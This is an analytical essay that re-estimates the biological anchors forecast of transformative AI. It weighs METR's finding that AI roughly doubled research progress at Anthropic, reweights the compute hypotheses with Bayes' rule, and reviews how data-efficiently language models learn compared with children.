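A doubling falls short of a manyfold increase, and AI accounts for only part of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, or about 2 to the power of 0.8. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". Transformative AI had therefore not arrived by October 2026 under the 2022 bar.

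Transformative AI may be close, however. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

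### How much faster the researchers are

Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling of progress is a bigger change than it sounds. Her argument depends on the difference between the speed of progress and the speed of the people producing it.

Progress comes from better algorithms and larger training runs. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so algorithms must account for all of it. If algorithms used to supply between half and two-thirds of progress, they now have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

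Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' work and from the compute they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ (research labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

If only labour has changed, it has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra's rough figure for today is tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

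On this basis she thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its safety policy, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, with AI automation as a plausible cause. METR (2026) separately reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* and found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. This is the best case that transformative AI has arrived under a weaker definition. But the company wrote the threshold to trigger precautions, and a doubling is far below the tenfold speed-up in Cotra's 2022 example.

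Other measurements suggest smaller gains for researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, a figure the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Even so, Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, finds that standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, but only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents put the median gain at 1.4 to 2 times for the value of their work and 3 times for its speed.

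Experiments are a better guide than self-reports, but the closest one available compares two AI models, so it doesn't estimate how much faster researchers are with AI than without it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in the full eight with Opus 4.6, an older model.

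### The dispute over research compute

Karthik Tadepalli's reply to METR, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), challenges how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers produce more ideas also has good reason to buy more compute for *experiments*. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes labour *k* times as productive and the company also increases experiment compute *k* times, progress speeds up *k* times, with 55% of the credit going to AI and 45% to compute.

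Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives the resulting split of METR's 80% as 44% for AI and 36% for experiment compute. Other causes account for the remaining 20%. The split assumes that the cost per unit of extra compute doesn't rise as the company uses more. Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false, because chips are scarce and Anthropic also needs them for training and serving customers. If that cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute use, AI's share would return to 80%.

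The two sides may partly be answering different questions. If the extra experiments were worth running only because AI could write and manage them, METR can reasonably credit AI with the whole effect. Tadepalli's objection is a bigger problem for Cotra's estimate of labour, because the squaring step in that estimate assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old path. If compute grew in step with labour, researchers would need to be only 2 to 3 times as productive, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

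| Quantity | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's overall progress (METR) | 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Part due to AI, at METR's 80% | 1.7 |
| Part due to AI, at Tadepalli's 44% | about 1.4 |
| Researchers' labour, if experiment compute did not speed up (Cotra) | 4 to 9 at first, perhaps 10 now |
| Researchers' labour, if experiment compute grew in step | 2 to 3 at first |

Under another rival explanation, AI contributed even less to the acceleration. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was late to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and each company has had the same single jump. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025,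 but thinks that AI explains most of the *current* acceleration. Its reasons are redacted, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

Even on nostalgebraist's account, the capabilities are real. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that anyone who doubts AI's role has to conclude that progress was easier than it seemed. Davidson takes the report as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is nearer, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more compute.

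### Forecasts of the remaining distance

At the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Lifland and colleagues belong to, everyone who wrote the update now thinks a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather keep its AIs and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 was below 4% under even their most aggressive model.

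Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects full automation to take much longer. Part of the difference comes from definitions, because a superhuman AI researcher is closer to Cotra's 2022 bar and full automation is closer to her 2020 one. But part of it is real disagreement, because Erdil doubts that software improvements alone would set off runaway progress.

The project's forecasts also have less independent support than the number of methods suggests. One method extends the recent rate of progress linearly and predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Another extends Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity and gives mid-2028. A third keeps only the runs of the project's earlier model that match METR's estimate, and its median is February 2027. All three rely on evidence from one company, and the third forecast would move later if Tadepalli's division of the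 credit is right.

A forecast of 2027 is a reason to expect the requirement to be not far above today's training runs, but it can't replace an observed run that has met the requirement. Treating the forecast as an observation would also be partly circular, because the anchors are meant to produce a forecast and this would use one as data. A reader who trusts the AI Futures Project can combine its dates with those from the reweighted anchors at the end, but would count the same evidence twice if they had already used its dates to adjust the weights.

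## Computing the new weights

Cotra's 2020 weights already include a penalty for the fact that nobody had built transformative AI by then. Anyone updating the weights today has to account for that penalty, or they will mark down the low-compute hypotheses twice for the same reason.

### The discount in the 2020 report

Before Cotra adjusted it, the lifetime hypothesis gave a substantial chance that the compute used to train AlphaStar, or less, would have been enough to train a transformative model. She doubted this because, if it were true, some company would already have paid for such a run.

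Cotra calls this an "efficient markets" argument, after the theory that prices reflect what investors know. If the lifetime hypothesis were true, the market would be badly underpricing AI companies and everything that goes into AI research. The economic value that models add each year could also jump directly from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, though new technologies seldom arrive so abruptly.

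Cotra turned the argument into a rule about how much of each probability curve to keep. She kept nothing below 1e23 FLOP and everything above 1e27. In between, the share she kept rose evenly with the exponent, from a quarter at 1e24 to half at 1e25 and three-quarters at 1e26. At 2020 prices, the absence of a successful run is strong evidence that $10 million of compute is not enough, weak evidence that $1 billion is not enough, and no evidence about $10 billion.

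The rule removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon network's and less than 5% of any other's. What remained of the lifetime curve had a higher median, 1e28 instead of 1e27. The hypothesis also became less credible, because it had put 30% of its probability in the wrong place. Cotra's charts don't show this loss, since her plotting software rescales every curve to the same area, so she allowed for it when she chose the weights. The 5% for the lifetime hypothesis is therefore a figure *after* the discount. (She calls the loss "almost a factor of ~2", but removing 30% lowers a weight by a factor of only 1.4. Without the argument she would presumably have chosen something between 7% and 10%.)

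In hindsight the argument looks weaker than it did in 2020. GPT-4's training run would have cost about $200 million at 2020 prices. Many companies could have afforded that, and such models have since become a business worth billions of dollars a year, yet nobody released one until 2023. Better algorithms explain some of the delay, but companies also hadn't tried training with that much compute, even though doing so turned out to be very valuable. This matters less now that they have trained models at that scale.

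### Counting each failure once

A training run of 1e26 FLOP, counted without credit for better algorithms, adds little to what Cotra had already assumed. Her 2020 rule discounted most of the range below 1e26 FLOP, so a failed run of that size can remove only the probability that remained there.

A rough calculation can use a bell curve centred on 1e27 with a standard deviation of 3.6 orders of magnitude, which loses almost exactly 30% under Cotra's rule. About 39% of the curve lies below 1e26. Her rule had already removed more than 28 of those 39 percentage points, so the failed run removes fewer than 11 more. This lowers the weight of the lifetime hypothesis from 5% to a little over 4%. Removing the full 39%, without accounting for the earlier discount, would wrongly give 3%.

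The same mistake can happen with larger runs if the curve and the weight don't match. The undiscounted weight of 7% or more goes with a curve centred on 1e27, and the discounted weight of 5% goes with a curve centred on 1e28. The calculations below use the discounted pair.

### Bayes' rule with six bell curves

Bayes' rule gives the update:

new weight ∝ old weight × likelihood

The likelihood is how probable the observation would be if the hypothesis were true. One multiplies each weight by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the new weights add up to 100%.

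Suppose the largest run so far is equivalent to 10^*F* FLOP on the 2020 scale and has not produced transformative AI. The likelihood of that failure is the share of the hypothesis's curve that lies above *F*. For a bell curve with median exponent *m* and spread *s*,

likelihood of "not yet" = 1 − Φ((*F* − *m*) / *s*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. A threefold yearly gain in algorithms puts a 1e26 run at about *F* = 28.9, the top of the range that the pretraining evidence supports.

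| Hypothesis | Median exponent | Spread | Share above 28.9 | Share from 28.9 to 30.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 28 | 3 | 38% | 22% |
| Short-horizon network | 31 | 2.5 | 80% | 28% |
| Genome | 33.5 | 2 | 99% | 9% |
| Medium-horizon network | 34.5 | 2.5 | 99% | 6% |
| Long-horizon network | 38 | 3 | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| Evolution | 41 | 4 | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| None of these | above the evolution range | – | 100% | 0% |

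The medians are Cotra's, slightly rounded, but the spreads are only illustrative. Her report gives a spread for just two of the curves, lifetime and evolution. Each is about five orders of magnitude wide and lopsided.

### If all we know is "not yet"

The lifetime hypothesis keeps 5% × 0.38 = 1.9%, and the short-horizon network keeps 20% × 0.80 = 16%. The others lose almost nothing. Dividing each product by their total, 92.4%, gives the new weights. The table also gives results for two other values of *F*: 26, which includes no gain from better algorithms, and 30.7, which includes a sixfold gain every year.

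| Hypothesis | 2020 weight | *F* = 26 | *F* = 28.9 | *F* = 30.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Short-horizon network | 20% | 20% | 17% | 13% |
| Genome | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Medium-horizon network | 30% | 31% | 32% | 33% |
| Long-horizon network | 15% | 15% | 16% | 18% |
| Evolution | 10% | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| None of these | 10% | 10% | 11% | 12% |

These changes are small, given that the last column assumes fifty thousand times as much 2020-equivalent compute as the *F* = 26 column. The lifetime hypothesis loses most of its weight, but it started with only 5%. The disagreement about algorithmic progress greatly affects where a run falls on Cotra's scale, but it changes no weight by more than about seven percentage points.

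The evolution hypothesis gains weight in every column. Its likelihood is already 99.9%, so it can gain only the weight that hypotheses requiring less compute lose. Even if failed runs had eliminated the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, evolution would have risen only to 13%. Failed runs cannot count against it until they come within a few orders of magnitude of 1e41 FLOP. The absence of transformative AI alone can only favour the anchors that require more compute. On these curves, it raises the mixture's median requirement from about 6e34 to nearly 2e35 FLOP. Giving evolution less than 10% would require a different kind of evidence.

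The calculation also assumes that the result of a run shows whether its compute was enough. This assumption is too strong, because a run with enough compute may still fail if the company chooses the wrong model size or kind of training. If there were only a 70% chance that sufficient compute would have been evident by now, the lifetime hypothesis would keep a weight of 3% instead of 2%, and the short-horizon network 18% instead of 17%.

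In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander reaches a much stronger verdict on short horizons, treating the "seconds" anchor as "ruled out" because existing AIs can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But the short-horizon hypothesis is about how soon feedback arrives in training, and a model that learns from quick feedback may still be able to do long tasks. The hypothesis also puts the compute needed at around 10^31 FLOP. Four-fifths of its probability curve lies above 10^28.9 FLOP and is still untested.

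### If the requirement is just ahead

Now suppose that transformative AI will turn out to need at most a hundred times more 2020-equivalent compute than the frontier has used so far. The likelihood is then the share of each curve between 28.9 and 30.9:

Φ((30.9 − *m*) / *s*) − Φ((28.9 − *m*) / *s*)

That window contains 28% of the short-horizon network's curve and less than 0.5% of evolution's, so a unit of weight on the short-horizon network counts about sixty times as much as a unit on evolution.

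| Hypothesis | 2020 weight | Within two orders of magnitude | Same, with wider curves | Even chance of "within two" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 11% | 8% | 6% |
| Short-horizon network | 20% | 59% | 41% | 36% |
| Genome | 10% | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | 30% | 19% | 35% | 26% |
| Long-horizon network | 15% | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| Evolution | 10% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| None of these | 10% | 0% | 0% | 6% |

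The wider curves are probably closer to Cotra's own. Her discount removed about 10% of the short-horizon curve. A bell curve centred on 1e31 would need a spread of about 4.5 to lose that much, and with a spread of 2.5 it would lose less than 2%. The other two network curves have the same uncertainty about model size, so they are presumably about as wide. The fourth column uses 4.5 for all three networks and Cotra's stated 5 for lifetime and evolution, and leaves the genome curve unchanged.

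With these spreads, no weight in the "not yet" results moves by more than about 1.5 percentage points. The "within two" results change a lot. The short-horizon network no longer has a majority, and the medium-horizon network is close behind it, because a wide curve centred on 3e34 still has some probability at 1e30. Keeping the original spreads but lengthening the window to four orders of magnitude has a similar effect, giving the short-horizon network 46%, the medium-horizon network 30% and the genome 15%.

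The weight on the evolution hypothesis still falls to 1.5% or less under all of these changes, and to under 1% with the longer window. If the requirement is close, the evolution hypothesis is almost certainly wrong, whatever one assumes about the spreads. The same evidence is much less informative about which of the hypotheses that require less compute is right.

This evidence does particularly little to distinguish the lifetime hypothesis from the short-horizon network. With the original spreads, the part of the lifetime curve that remains above 10^28.9 FLOP has a median of about 4e30 FLOP, close to the short-horizon network's 1e31, so the two now predict nearly the same compute requirement. The short-horizon network had four times the weight of the lifetime hypothesis in 2020, and here it has about five times. Separating them requires evidence about how models learn.

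The difference between the two updates matters to anyone who takes a compute requirement from the 2020 report. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a central requirement of 1e36.5 FLOP and a range of 1e33 to 1e41, based on Cotra's distribution. If the only observation is "not yet", the central figure is still reasonable, although about 28% of the updated probability lies below 1e33. If the requirement is within two orders of magnitude of today's frontier, the whole range is too high.

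### The circularity in assuming nearness

The "within two" column assumes that the requirement is between 28.9 and 30.9 and weights the hypotheses by whether they agree. But the anchors are supposed to help estimate the requirement, so a date calculated from those weights would only repeat the assumption. Alexander quotes Epoch AI figures that imply effective compute (compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) grows 10.7-fold a year. At that pace, two orders of magnitude take about two years, so the forecast would be late 2028 however many synapses the brain has.

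Someone who already has a view of where the requirement lies can leave out the anchors. According to *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo did this by keeping Cotra's framework but replacing the anchors with his own estimates of the compute required. The post objects that estimating this compute is the hard part. That is true, but a forecaster who estimates it openly at least avoids presenting a personal judgment as a result from biology. The "within two" weights are still useful for working out what nearness would imply about how AI systems learn.

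A forecaster can also use evidence of nearness without assuming the conclusion. After the "not yet" update, the mixture gives about a 10% chance that the requirement lies in the next two orders of magnitude, as do the narrow and wide curves separately. How much new evidence raises that figure depends on how much more probable the evidence would be if the requirement were near than if it were far. Evidence ten times as probable if the requirement is near raises the chance to about 54%, and reaching 90% takes evidence nearly eighty times as probable.

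The last column of the table shows the weights for someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the requirement is near. Each is the average of the "within two" weight and the weight if the requirement is farther away. Evolution still has a weight of 6%, because it has about 12% in the farther-away case, which gets half of the probability.

METR's measurement of research speed at Anthropic is the right sort of evidence because it doesn't depend on estimates of the brain. It is hard to decide how strongly it favours the view that transformative AI is near. A doubling of research speed would be surprising if transformative AI needed a trillion times more compute, but less surprising if it needed ten thousand times more, which is also outside the window. A ratio of ten to one seems defensible, though nobody has derived a ratio, and eighty to one would be hard to justify from a single company's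 results.

Estimates of the compute requirement that don't start from biology could also help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", which Barnett and Besiroglu published in 2023. It uses scaling laws, the regular patterns in how models improve with more compute and data, to put an upper bound on the compute that transformative AI would need. An upper bound can count against the anchors with high compute estimates, which failed runs cannot do. The Direct Approach is not entirely independent of Cotra's work, though, because she also used scaling laws to estimate how much data her brain-sized networks would need. If the laws stop holding before models become transformative, both methods will be wrong.

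Forecasters' opinions are a less stable guide. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that its author's estimated chance of AI fully automating AI research by the start of 2029 fell from about 25% at the start of that year to about 15% after OpenAI released GPT-5. The AI Futures Project has since moved sharply the other way. Treating its 35% to 65% chance of AI beating top experts before 2028 as the probability of nearness gives evolution a weight of 8% if the chance is 35% and 4.5% if it is 65%.

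Some people have lowered the weight on the evolution hypothesis further. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects criticisms of the hypothesis and includes a version of the model in which Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher at Apollo Research, lowers its weight to 3%. Someone who chose that figure only because they thought the requirement was near would have to be about 78% sure that it lies within the next two orders of magnitude.

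Hobbhahn worked in the opposite order. According to *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he first collected his disagreements with Cotra's report, then adapted the model, and only then saw that the forecast timelines had become shorter. He says he would have argued for longer timelines if his disagreements had implied them. This order avoids the circularity as long as the objections to each anchor are sound in themselves.

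## The lifetime anchor: what data-hungry models say about human learning

Cotra gave the lifetime hypothesis only 5% weight, largely because models need far more data than people do. But the hypothesis is about compute, and a model can train on many human lifetimes of data with less than one lifetime's compute, as GPT-3 did.

### Lifetimes of text and lifetimes of compute

Meta published unusually full figures for its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the calculation used earlier for GPT-3 gives

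6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP

which matches Meta's own total. To convert GPT-3's text into lifetimes, Cotra assumed a reading speed of about three tokens a second. At that speed Llama's text would take 5.2e12 seconds to read, or 5,200 lifetimes of a billion seconds each.

Llama's network is much slower than a brain. Running it takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so at three tokens a second it performs 2.4e12 FLOP per second, about 1/400 of Cotra's figure for the brain. Training costs about three times as much as running, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. Together these give

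5,200 × 1/412 × 3 ≈ 38 lifetimes of compute

Dividing 3.8e25 by the anchor of 1e24 gives the same answer, so the figures are consistent.

The two results are uncertain for different reasons. Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed would put Llama's compute anywhere from 0.4 to 3,800 lifetimes, but it doesn't affect the 5,200 lifetimes of text. That figure depends on how much language a person takes in, and Cotra makes the generous assumption that a person reads day and night for 32 years, taking in three billion tokens. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites research suggesting that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. At that rate, ten million words a year, a person would hear about 320 million words in 32 years, and Llama's text would come to nearly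 40,000 lifetimes.

Either way, the comparison exaggerates how badly models learn, because Llama was learning law, chemistry, programming and many languages, which is more than anyone masters in a lifetime. To find out how much data a model needs to learn what a person knows, researchers would have to train it on only as much data as a person gets.

### How much of the data hunger is a choice

Companies train their models on so much text partly because text has been cheap. A given compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a small one on a lot. In 2020 most researchers preferred large models, and GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that preference in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found, as *Unifying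 Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) summarises it, that parameters and tokens should grow roughly in proportion. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher with about the same compute, using a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text.

Developers have since moved to even more training data per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 39 tokens per parameter. Companies also want models that are cheap to run, so they train small models on far more data for their size. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the ratio for some of them at about 2,000.

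A brain cannot make this trade because it gets only one childhood of experience, so it can learn more only by spending more compute on each moment. By Chinchilla's rule, a network with 3e14 parameters, Cotra's central guess for a brain-sized model, should be trained on 6e15 tokens, or two million lifetimes of text. Evolution may therefore have built a brain that uses compute inefficiently because experience was scarce. A machine with plenty of data might then reach the same ability with less than a lifetime's compute, which would favour the lifetime hypothesis.

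Hoffmann and colleagues' formula shows how far this argument goes. It predicts a model's pretraining loss from its parameters *N* and its tokens *D*:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other two terms are the penalties for having too small a model and too little data. Making the model larger reduces only the first penalty. With the published constants, an infinitely large network would still need about 3.2 trillion tokens, a fifth of what Llama used, to match the loss predicted for Llama. Epoch AI later corrected the constants, which lowers the fraction to about an eleventh. The choice of model size therefore explains a factor of roughly five to eleven in a gap of 5,200 or more.

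The formula assumes that the model reads each token once. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that such laws do not distinguish new text from text the model has already read. A child can think about a sentence again, and a model can reread it, so the formula may understate what a learner can get from a little data, a possibility that has to be tested directly.

### Training on a child's share of words

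The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to training on either 10 million words or 100 million, which is roughly what a child hears by the age of ten. Its main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people agree with the answer key just under 90% of the time, and their pooled judgments agree with it about 96% of the time.

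Models do fairly well on this test. Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first round that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a way that resembles how people learn. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Bazin and colleagues report that it scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million.

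The results are much worse on constructions that linguists consider hard to learn from examples alone. To turn "the boy who is tall is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, while a learner who relied on word order would move the first. Children follow the structure of the sentence, but models trained on transcripts of conversations with children did not reliably do so. In another study that Bazin and colleagues review, models did little better than chance on question formation whether they were trained on 10 million words or 50 million, both within the range a child hears.

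Knowledge of the world is weaker still. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that models scored only a few points above chance (50%) on a test of basic world knowledge. The 2026 results are similar. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the public leaderboard for the 10-million-word track as of 8 September. The top entry came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that carried out the research itself. The ten models compared in the paper scored between 36% and 41% on everyday physical reasoning, where guessing gives 37.5%.

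Recent grammar scores are lower than GPT-BERT's. The same ten models scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, and *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score in the 100-million-word track in May was 80.75%. A rule change probably explains part of the drop. Since 2025 the organisers have limited entrants to about ten passes through their data, after finding in 2024 that extra passes improved results. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) call hundreds of repetitions implausible as a model of childhood. The limit makes sense for studying children, but a company trying to build transformative AI would not have to follow it.

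*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong et al., 2024) describes a model trained on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of six months and two years, about 1% of the child's waking hours. The model learned to match the images with the words spoken at the time. It could then pick which of four pictures showed a named object about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This shows that a general learning method can connect some words to objects from very little experience, but naming objects is among the easiest parts of learning a language.

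All these models resemble children in how much data they get, but not in how much compute they use. BabyLM's organisers set no limit on compute, but Choshen and colleagues think it unlikely that entries use more than a child does. Charpentier and colleagues' 100-million-word baseline has about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats, which took about 1e18 FLOP. By Cotra's figure, a five-year-old's brain has performed more than 1e23 FLOP, which is more than 100,000 times as much.

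| Learner | Words of language | Total compute (FLOP) | FLOP per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child aged five | 5e7 | 2e23 | 3e15 |
| Person aged 32 who never stops reading | 2e9 | 1e24 | 4e14 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1e13 | 4e25 | 3e12 |
| GPT-3 | 2e11 | 3e23 | 1e12 |
| BabyLM baseline, 2025 | 1e8 | 1e18 | 1e10 |

A child's brain performs about a thousand times as many operations per word as Llama's training did, and hundreds of thousands of times as many as the BabyLM model's. The models' word counts assume 1.3 tokens per word and exclude repeats. Most of the brain's activity goes into seeing, moving and everything else a child does, so these ratios overstate the computation spent on language. Still, BabyLM's results show only what a model can learn from about as many words as a child hears, using a tiny fraction of a child's compute.

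### Spending compute to save data

Kim and colleagues tested whether extra compute can make up for missing data. They used only 200 million tokens of web text and set no limit on compute. The usual methods soon stopped working because, with too many passes over the text or too many parameters, models began to memorise it and their predictions on new text got worse.

Two changes helped. The first was much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small and so discourages memorising. The best setting for large models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it performance kept improving as models grew. The second was to train several models separately and average their predictions. By extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models, Kim and colleagues estimate that the two changes together match what the standard method would achieve with 5.17 times as much data. A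 single model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the gain from averaging, so most of the benefit does not require a huge final system.

They saved more data when they trained an existing model further on mathematics. Their method, using 4 billion tokens, beat ordinary training on 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. But that model had already learned language from an ordinary, very large dataset, so the result is weak evidence about learning from scratch.

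Other researchers have also found real but limited savings. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) finds that, beyond some point, it is better to use extra compute for a larger model than for repeating the data. Strong weight decay reduces the paper's measure of overfitting by about 70%. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) tests a model that passes each token through the same layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding parameters that could memorise the text. Trained on 10 million words, this model averaged 46.2 across three tests, against 45.1 for the best standard model. The score peaked at 16 repetitions and then fell slightly.

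These savings are far too small to close the gap, and we can't multiply them together because several of the methods prevent the same overfitting. The experiments used only around 1e19 FLOP for each of the larger models, so nobody has tried anything close to a child's 1e23. Kim and colleagues' extrapolation already allows for unlimited compute, so it suggests that more compute would add little with their methods, though a different method might use it better.

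### Why people need less

If neither model size nor extra compute explains most of the difference, something else about human learning must. Researchers have proposed five main explanations, which have different consequences for the lifetime hypothesis. A lifetime's compute becomes a more plausible guide to what training requires if the human advantage comes from something engineers can easily copy, but it omits part of what training requires if the advantage comes from something they lack.

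Counting words may leave out most of what people learn from. If the senses deliver about a million bits a second, a person receives about 1e15 bits in a lifetime. Llama's tokens carry at most about 17 bits each, or less than 3e14 bits in all. By this measure, a person receives about four times as much data as Llama. This would support the lifetime hypothesis, because the brain's 1e24 FLOP already includes the computation for processing sight and sound, and companies have plenty of video.

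But most sensory data is repetitive, and people can manage without much of it. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two and went on to write books. Images have not helped BabyLM models either. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baselines. That was a weak test, because few people entered and the organisers supplied preprocessed images, which Charpentier and colleagues say may have held the models back. People probably get some of their knowledge of the physical world, where BabyLM models do worst, from sensory data, but much less of their skill with grammar.

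People also choose their experiences. A child who doesn't understand something can ask about it, or pick it up and drop it. Language models mostly train on whatever text comes next. In 2025 BabyLM introduced a track in which models learned from a larger model's feedback. The winning entry wrote story endings, which a Llama model graded. None of the entries in this track outperformed the models in the 100-million-word track that only read text.

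Choosing experience may matter more at a larger scale. Companies already select their training data carefully, and Cotra's two to five years of preparation could include improvements like the twelvefold reduction that Patel and Han measured. That reduction therefore supports the lifetime hypothesis a little, but it is much smaller than the data gap.

The order of learning looks like a poor explanation. Adults speak simply to small children, and children meet harder sentences as they grow up. Imitating this progression was the most popular approach among BabyLM's entrants in 2025, but Bazin and colleagues find no consistent gain when researchers choose the order by hand. Choosing training material based on the model's progress works better. The simplicity of the language doesn't seem to matter much either, since one model scored the same on BLiMP whether it was trained on 4.3 million words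 of conversations with children or the same amount of Wikipedia.

A better learning rule would explain much more. Models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Brains may use a method that learns more from each example. Some indirect evidence suggests that current training leaves useful information in the data. Averaging several models would not help so much if each had already learned everything it could from the text, and BabyLM's winners have mostly changed the training task or the network's design. If this explanation is right, the lifetime hypothesis is probably false as Cotra defined it, because researchers in 2020 didn't have the missing rule. It would also make a sudden, very large fall in compute requirements more likely later, if someone finds the rule.

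The remaining explanation is that people inherit a head start. Linguists have long argued that children hear too few examples to work out grammar without some built-in constraints. The failures on question formation fit that argument, though Bazin and colleagues say the failures don't prove it. A different learning method could still succeed without the constraints.

If inheritance is the main reason, a childhood is only the last part of human training, and 1e24 FLOP leaves out the computation evolution used for the rest. Pretraining would then be closer to evolution than to childhood, and the fairer comparison with a child would be how fast a *trained* model learns something new. The genome is too small to hold much learned content, but it could hold a good learning rule, so the last two explanations overlap. They also seem the most likely, because researchers have tried cheap versions of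 the other three and gained little. If either is right, engineers in 2020 lacked something important that every baby has, which weakens the case for using the lifetime anchor as a forecast.

### The two tests of 2022

When Cotra revised her forecasts in 2022, she described two results that would show models learning as efficiently as people. A model already trained on many video games could learn to play a new one decently within a few hours. Or the training process itself could be as efficient, so that a model did well on language tasks after reading only as many words as a person does in a lifetime.

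Cotra had already explained why some impressive results didn't count. Language models could pick up a pattern from two or three examples in a prompt, but a person would see the same pattern almost at once. The EfficientZero system learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, but she objected that it spent most of this time learning how the game worked, such as that the paddle moves left and right, which a person would grasp in under a minute.

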